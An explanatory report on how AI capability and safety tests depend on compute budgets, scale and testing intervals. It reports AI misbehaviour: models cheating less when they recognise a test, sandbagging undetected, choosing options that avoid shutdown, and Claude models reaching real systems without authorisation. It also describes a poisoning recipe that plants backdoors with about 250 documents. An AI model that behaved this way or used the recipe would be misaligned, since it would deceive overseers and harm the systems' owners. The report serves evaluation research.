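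A run with a budget of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's set in the McFadyen study, would cost about $3,600 per model. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, each success would cost an attacker about $33.

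These were only cyber tasks, and AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the models' abilities from those of the software around them. METR's results suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, explains part of the effect. Across 289 tasks in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needed grew as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that would do the most damage. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20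 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, as METR does for software, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that budget. That would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

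More compute does not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. Many biology tasks don't provide such quick feedback, so a large budget may help less with them, but AISI has not tested this.

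### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes two cases that differ in how far extra reasoning can raise a model's score. Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on one problem. In the first case, extra tokens improve its answers up to about 100,000 and then stop helping. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 were like this. In the second case, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, the model keeps improving with a million tokens or more, although it was never trained on attempts that long.

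A single unusually long training task should not affect the measurement, so Tillman sets the boundary, N, by a percentile. Tasks that used at most N FLOP each must account for 99% of all the training compute. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the real improvement with the one expected from extending the curve f that fits the results below N:

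performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose a model's score rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the compute spent on one task at test time, and reaches 60% with an amount of compute N. Extending the curve gives 80% at 100 times N. If the model scores only 72% there, it has gained 12 of the expected 20 points, so the slope is 0.6 times the expected one. If more compute beyond that point adds nothing, the ceiling on useful compute is 100 times N.

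Tillman believes that AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields, and that the ceiling may often be extremely high or absent. The timing fits AISI's finding that models since November 2025 can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. But outsiders cannot tell whether a model has gone beyond N, because a tester's usual budget is not the same as N and they do not know how much compute companies spend on each task in training.

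The developer does know. If the model improves only up to N, the developer can test it at N and see close to its best performance. If the model improves far beyond N, the developer has no obvious budget at which to stop testing. A test at 1,000 times N could take longer than the developer is willing to delay a release, and users could still run the model at that budget later.

### What a score means after release

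A score describes a model working with a particular token budget, set of tools and number of attempts, all of which can change once people use it. If the price of a token halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens, which adds about five points in AISI's example. Software that does the same work with fewer tokens can have the same effect. AISI says that its results, obtained with simple software, understate what models could do with better tools, and that performance would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. Anyone can also continue training a model whose weights are public, perhaps with a better method than its developer had.

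A flattened curve offers some reassurance, but only if the model itself has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues note that a limit on time or steps can also flatten the curve. Software that fails to summarise earlier work can have the same effect, because the model then runs out of room in its context window. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the developer has to allow for further gains when deciding how far below a capability threshold the score must be to count as safe.

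An old model's results with a large budget are not a reliable substitute for a new model's. Newer models do better on average, but AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Tests with small budgets are still useful for following trends. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its measures because the latest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Tests with small budgets also show what someone with little money could do, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs results from budgets at least as large as a well-funded attacker would use.

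## How unwanted behaviour changes with model size and number of queries

A model can have a capability that it rarely uses. It may be able to write a convincing lie whenever a tester asks for one, but lie to only one user in 100,000. Testers measure a capability by trying to get the best possible result out of the model, and a tendency by counting how often the model does something under ordinary conditions.

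There is less reason to expect tendencies to scale smoothly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people wrote, including their errors and prejudices, so a lower loss can make a given behaviour more or less common. Post-training then changes many tendencies on purpose and may change others by accident.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which models get worse as their training loss improves. The contest received 99 entries. The organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Entrants could check their tasks on GPT-3 beforehand, so the organisers also used private models that the entrants had no access to.

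Eleven entries won a prize. Hired reviewers agreed with at least 98% of the intended answers they checked in each winning task, so wrong answer keys cannot explain the results. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | Repeating a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| Imitation of common human errors | 1 | Concluding that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
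| An easier task hides inside the real one | 4 | Answering a question after someone has inserted the word "not" |
| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | Judging whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet won |

Many of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, scores fell at first but rose again once models were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, scores on every task either followed this U shape or stayed flat. GPT-4's success on the betting task, Hindsight Neglect, was the same kind of reversal. The U shape may arise because a medium-sized model can do the easier hidden task but not the real one.

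A trend can also reverse for the worse. In one winning task, the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains an instruction. Attackers similarly hide commands in web pages that a model will read. Models got better at ignoring the instruction as they grew, up to a point, and then got worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would therefore have expected the larger ones to be safer.

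The contest shows that inverse scaling exists, but not how common it is, because the entrants were looking for it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of its frequency on ordinary benchmarks. The share of problems on which larger models did worse ranged from 3.9% in a set of science and mathematics exams to 11.3% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On such problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because such problems can only be identified by their results.

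Most of these tasks mainly test skill, but researchers have found the same pattern in behaviour that matters for safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models with more parameters showed more social bias and repeated more falsehoods. It also describes tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) fits separate power laws to different kinds of questions, including a set about AI risk, and finds that scale affects them unequally. If error on one kind falls with compute C as C^(−0.10) and error on another as C^(−0.05), both errors shrink, but the ratio of the second to the first grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute.

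### Recognising a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests. If this ability grew predictably with model size, developers could forecast when their tests would become unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports such a scaling law from 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

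Chaudhary and colleagues looked inside the models for the ability to tell tests from real use. Each layer of a network represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over prompts that resembled tests, did the same for prompts that resembled real use, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a probe, gives a direction along which the layer may separate the two kinds of prompt. They then used the probe to sort 400 new prompts, half of each kind.

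Chaudhary and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The distance from 0.5 rose with model size, and they described the rise as a power law. The power law cannot hold indefinitely, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

The evidence for this law was thin. Most of the model families had only one or two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected that those models had seen test questions in training. GPT-OSS-20B's score also changed substantially with the prompt template. The trend uses only the best layer of each model, which slightly favours large models because they usually have more layers to choose from.

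Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts, but tested more sizes within each family. Manek also simply asked each model whether a prompt came from a test or from real use:

| Model | Parameters | AUROC of the best probe | Right answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
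| | 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 49% |
| | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

The probe's score rises and falls with size among the Qwen models and falls steadily with size among the Gemma models. The two measures also give conflicting results. The highest probe score, 0.87, came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that did no better than guessing when asked. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out. The two studies mostly used different models, so the earlier curve may still describe the ones it was fitted to, but it is not much use for forecasting if it fails in the next two families.

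A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring use, because they use a second AI model to judge whether the audited model's sense of being tested affected a specific choice. According to cheema, this happened in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The share has risen in the most recent models, but a few models that differ in size, data and post-training cannot establish a scaling law.

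A small experiment suggests that the effect of telling a model it is being tested can change abruptly between models with similar pretraining losses. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate of cheating from 57% to 53%, and Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The models' pretraining losses differ by only 0.011. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single environment. If it holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would understate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

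### Four models trained together

Comparisons between successive models cannot isolate the effect of size, because developers change their post-training as well. Kaplan avoided part of this problem in the December 2026 article by comparing four models that went through post-training at the same time. Anthropic scored them for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. 机器之心 gives the scores, from the smallest base model to the largest:

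| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If size made no difference, the four models would still fall in exactly this order by chance one time in 24. But Kaplan has a reason to expect this order. In Anthropic's experience, a stronger base model is better at applying what it learned in alignment training to situations the training did not cover. He sees more danger in reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score by any means.

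Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest on recognising tests. Its low score for unwanted behaviour may reflect better behaviour in general, better behaviour when it suspects a test, or both. Test recognition cannot easily explain the whole trend, because the scores already fall across the three smaller models, and the largest drop is between Sonnet and Opus. But to tell how much of the improvement is real, auditors would have to measure how each model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

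### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant unwanted behaviour in a model. Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish documents that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. This learned behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

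Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained half on about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on about 10 or 40. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing some ordinary writing, then the trigger, then gibberish. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

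The poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

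Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. They again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German at a trigger. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

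The result covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters, and printing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Further training on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that a larger training set offers protection. Testing the finished model is unlikely to help either, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone enters the trigger phrase. A tester who does not know the phrase could send millions of ordinary queries without finding it.

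### What a test without failures can rule out

Even without an attacker, a behaviour can be too rare to appear in testing. Suppose that a tester sends a model 900 queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the queries are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^900. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

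(1 − p)^900 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0033, or about 1 in 300

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials. The table shows what such a result allows once many people use the model:

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 in 300 | 3.3 million |
| 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 33,000 |
| 9 million | 1 in 3 million | 330 |

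The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test provides no evidence of that. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that a deployed model may process billions of queries in a day, while a test might use thousands. A developer can wait for complaints about minor faults and then fix them, but even one response with instructions that would help someone make a weapon may be too many.

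### Forecasting the worst query

A test usually records only whether each answer was acceptable. One query might produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and another once in a trillion, but a tester who tries each once will probably record two passes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures these probabilities and uses them to predict failures that have not yet happened.

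The method has four steps:

1. The tester collects queries of the kind that users will send, and estimates for each one the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. The tester ranks the queries and keeps the ten with the highest probabilities. In a sample of 900, one query in 900 reaches the highest of these values, and one in 90 reaches the tenth highest.
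3. The tester fits a curve to these ten points. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, the curve is −ln Q(n) = K / n^c, where K and c are fitted constants.
4. The tester extends the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve in the third step is a power law like the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's pass rates, with the number of queries in place of compute. Jones and colleagues justify the curve with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Under this theory, these values follow one of three patterns for many different distributions, and the curve corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

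In an example with invented numbers, the tenth-highest probability in a sample of 900 is 0.01% and the highest is 0.1%. For simplicity, the curve passes exactly through these two points, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75:

| Number of queries | −ln Q | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 900 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 9,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 90,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

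A tester who took one answer to each of the 900 queries would almost certainly see no failures. But the curve predicts that the worst of 90,000 such queries will fail about once in 50 attempts, and that about one query in 6 million will fail at least 10% of the time.

The chance of at least one failure depends on the combined risk of all the queries, not only on the worst one. If each of 90,000 queries had a 0.005% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure among them would be about 99%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the curve to forecast this combined risk.

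### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The team made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results on much larger samples. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

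Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, some as small as 100, the share was 72%. The average error across those sample sizes was a factor of about 50, which is possible only if many of the remaining forecasts were wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these large errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than 2 percentage points.

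Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the queries' scores instead of only the worst ten, did so 72% of the time.

For most of these tests, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute, because a single pass through the network gives the probability of every token in the sentence, but it doesn't count answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each answer contained a key term. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

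However, sampling many answers per query removes much of the method's advantage, because taking 100 answers to each of 900 queries uses about as much compute as taking one answer to each of 90,000. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this compute by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst ten.

The researchers also forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the team tested how each set affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in which one option might involve gaining power or avoiding being switched off. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing such an option was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Anthropic's summary gives only these figures, but the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no instructions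 in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model's choice on an invented question may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

### When the forecasts fail

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the queries in the test, and differ only in number. A developer can try to ensure this by taking test queries from past use or a small trial release. The assumption fails if people find new uses for the model, or if a new tool puts it in situations that no earlier query described.

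The forecast also fails when attackers adapt, because it treats each query as an independent draw. An attacker who gets a promising answer will refine that query and try again. In the invented example, the worst of 90,000 queries produces the unwanted behaviour about 2% of the time. Someone who found that query and repeated it 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting the behaviour at least once, and could then publish the query for others to use. Refining the query could make the behaviour more likely than it is for any query in the original distribution.

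A small sample can miss a dangerous group of queries. If one query in 10,000 belongs to such a group, a sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none. The ten highest probabilities then come from ordinary queries, and the curve fitted to them contains no information about the group.

Failures can cluster in a narrow set of conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is about one case in 120 million transcripts, but the figure is nearly meaningless as a failure rate because all four cases happened in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. In those tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration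 error had connected it to the internet. A forecast based on a random sample of the other transcripts would have been of little use for estimating the risk in those tests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample, but going from 900 queries to a billion would mean a factor of more than a million. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking it would require generating the billion queries. Any flaw in the test also affects the forecast. If a model recognises the test queries and behaves better on them, every measured probability will be too low, and so will the forecast.

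Developers can reduce some of these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest probability of unwanted behaviour among real users' queries and refitting the curve as new queries arrive. This would show whether usage has shifted and how much longer the model could run at low risk, but only after the model has been released.

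## Deciding when to test and how much margin to leave

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability only after release cannot undo what users have already done with it. Developers therefore have to decide how often to test models that are still improving, and how far below a capability threshold a model must score for further scaling to be safe. Research on scaling offers two lessons about these decisions that seem to conflict.

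### Predictable growth and surprising skills

If general ability grows predictably, a developer knows roughly how much stronger its next model will be. The developer can then prepare safeguards before training starts and test after set increases in compute instead of testing every saved copy of a model.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, accept that general ability grows this way but warn that particular skills may not. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The score was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion.

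Even without sudden growth in ability, a model can have a skill that nobody knows about until someone gives it an input that calls for it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this by asking language models to predict whether criminal defendants would offend again, a task they considered unsuitable for any language model. The largest model had 52 billion parameters and was not built for this task, but it was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants for American courts. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending more than twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones.

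The two lessons are compatible because they apply to different decisions. Predictable growth helps a developer decide when to test next, and the chance of surprises is a reason to test broadly each time. A developer that tests often but only for known dangers will miss a skill that nobody is tracking. Testing for everything only once a year may reveal a skill long after it became dangerous.

### Intervals measured in effective compute

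Broad tests are slow, so developers looked for a rule that would let them test only occasionally without a model passing a threshold between tests. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set.

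Anthropic also left a safety margin, or "buffer". It designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it considered dangerous, and aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model fell just short of the trigger in one round of testing, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

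Anthropic's planned test for autonomy shows how a developer can build a margin into the scoring. The model would attempt tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries. The alarm would go off when the model passed half the tasks. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about an even chance of passing a given task, so the alarm would go off while the model was still very unreliable.

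If a model triggered the warning before the necessary protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would tightly restrict access to its weights and consider deleting them. Before each training run, staff would also forecast the model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next safety level.

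Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. None of the three companies published measurements to justify its multiple.

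### Why the companies changed their rules

Anthropic fell short of its own policy in several ways during the first year, according to its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It relied on rough predictions instead, because its methods could not predict a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, partly because capabilities were then growing fairly smoothly with scale.

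Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit from three months to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The company had found that the shorter limit led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. The policy also replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement to estimate how further scaling and research would change the results, because the company no longer thought anyone could justify a precise number.

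Anthropic dropped the fourfold interval when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

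Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

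Anthropic now has to disclose more, but it uses its own judgement, instead of a numerical interval, to decide whether a model is significantly more capable. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell when an analysis is due, although the old interval was also hard to check because it depended on internal estimates of effective compute.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their multiples in 2025. OpenAI's April revision requires tests for any new deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, including some agents that only its own staff use. Google DeepMind's February revision calls for regular tests with an alert level that should trip if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or adjust the alert level. Tests are still meant to come before a model reaches the dangerous level, but the policy doesn't rely on one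 multiple always being suitable.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets developers choose their own testing intervals. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they must describe and justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or inference compute, among other measures. They must also complete a full risk assessment before release.

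The Code also requires forecasts and a safety margin. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its existing models has reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code gives no number for the margin, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

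It is more specific about how long testing should take. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes its guidance that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. OpenAI gave METR almost exactly this long with GPT-5, granting access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release. METR spent three of those weeks on active work and shared preliminary results six days before release, which left OpenAI little time to act on a serious problem. This was still apparently the longest documented access period for any recent model at the time.

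### The argument for a fixed interval

The case for testing at fixed multiples of effective compute has three premises:

1. Dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute.
2. Each round of tests comes close to the best performance that anyone could get from the model.
3. The safety margin is larger than the growth before the next round plus the error in the tests.

If all three are true, no model can reach the dangerous level without setting off the alarm first. When everything is expressed in multiples of effective compute, the last premise becomes:

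margin > interval × test error

With Anthropic's original margin of a factor of six and interval of a factor of four, the test error had to be less than a factor of 1.5. The rule would fail if people could get as much capability from the model as the tests would have shown in a model with 1.5 times its effective compute.

Three-digit addition is an obvious counterexample to smooth growth in capabilities, since GPT-3's score jumped from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. But a developer that took the 8% seriously would still have had some warning. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 13 times the compute of the smaller one. A developer scaling up gradually from the smaller model would have run one test between those scores by testing at every fourfold or sixfold increase in compute, and three by testing at every doubling.

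An interval offers no such protection if a skill goes from absent to dangerous between one test and the next. Fine-tuning can reveal some of these skills early, and Snell and colleagues found that it gave a lead of 1.9 to 4.3 times in compute. The lead exceeded a fourfold interval on only one of four benchmarks, but a twofold interval on three. A developer that relies on fine-tuning for early warning therefore has a good reason to choose the twofold interval.

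Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 policy that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a model can do. It tried to allow for later improvements by counting a model as dangerous if further post-training could make it so for less than 1% of the total training cost. That allowance now looks small. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, and users can add compute at test time without further training.

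A developer can measure how much its tests missed by retesting an old model with the newest techniques and comparing the result with the original score. If the old model now performs as well as the original tests would have suggested for a model with three times its effective compute, the tests underestimated it by a factor of three. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute would then need a margin of more than 12 times (3 × 4). This method does not help if a model deliberately performs badly in both rounds. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, so a developer also needs some independent evidence that its models are not underperforming on purpose.

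The weakest premise is that the margin is large enough. Developers define thresholds by what someone could do with a model, but they define the intervals between tests by compute. To compare the two, a developer must know how quickly the dangerous skill grows with compute. Scaling laws for loss do not give this rate, and Anthropic could not establish it even for its own tests.

### What a step in compute does to a skill

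With the compute exponent of 0.178 derived earlier, multiplying compute by k multiplies the excess loss by k^(−0.178). The excess loss therefore falls by about 12% when compute doubles, 22% when it quadruples and 27% when it increases sixfold.

Suppose that a model has an excess loss of 0.200 and succeeds at two dangerous tasks 5% of the time. For the gradual skill, each fall of 0.01 in the loss multiplies the odds of success by 1.22. For the steep skill, the same fall multiplies them by 2.23. With these invented numbers, the steps have the following effects:

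| Increase in compute | Excess loss | Success rate, gradual skill | Success rate, steep skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 5% | 5% |
| Twofold | 0.177 | 8% | 25% |
| Fourfold | 0.156 | 11% | 64% |
| Sixfold | 0.145 | 14% | 81% |

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the developer would not know whether its next model will succeed 11% or 64% of the time. It would need results from several of its own models to estimate how steeply each skill improves, and it should then set the testing interval by the dangerous skill that improves most steeply. If it wants no success rate to rise from 5% to more than 30% between tests, a twofold interval is short enough in this example and a fourfold interval is too long.

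The calculation also covers only pretraining. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capabilities index, although their pretraining losses were almost identical. A developer that measured effective compute by pretraining loss alone would have seen no reason to run new tests for o3. Anthropic's time limit would have required new tests, which is a strong argument for setting both a compute interval and a time interval.

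### Faster progress and the time between tests

When progress speeds up, testing at fixed compute intervals leaves testers less time to finish each round, while testing at fixed calendar intervals leaves them the same amount of time but lets the models change more between rounds.

This difference became important in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its best estimate is that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

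Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Readers cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

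Anthropic's policy contains an example that makes it possible to turn these rates into time between tests. It supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, which makes effective compute grow ninefold. Twice the rate of progress means two normal years of growth in one, or 81-fold. More generally, progress at r times the normal rate makes effective compute grow by a factor of 9^r a year. The table applies this to METR's estimates:

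| Rate of progress | Time for twofold growth | Time for fourfold growth | Time for sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 1.4 times normal | 2.7 months | 5.4 months | 7.0 months |
| 1.9 times normal | 2.0 months | 4.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 2.8 times normal | 1.4 months | 2.7 months | 3.5 months |

These times are rough, because METR measured an index score and the conversion assumes that every one-point gain requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. Even so, a company may have little time between rounds of tests. At 1.9 times the normal rate, a twofold interval would require a new round every two months, and each round would take about one month if the testers followed the EU's guidance.

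A calendar rule has the opposite problem. In six months at the normal rate, effective compute grows threefold, well within Anthropic's old sixfold margin. At twice that rate it grows ninefold, which exceeds the margin, so a developer whose model passed one round comfortably could have a model well beyond the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic must also analyse significantly stronger models between reports, which reduces this risk if the company recognises them in time.

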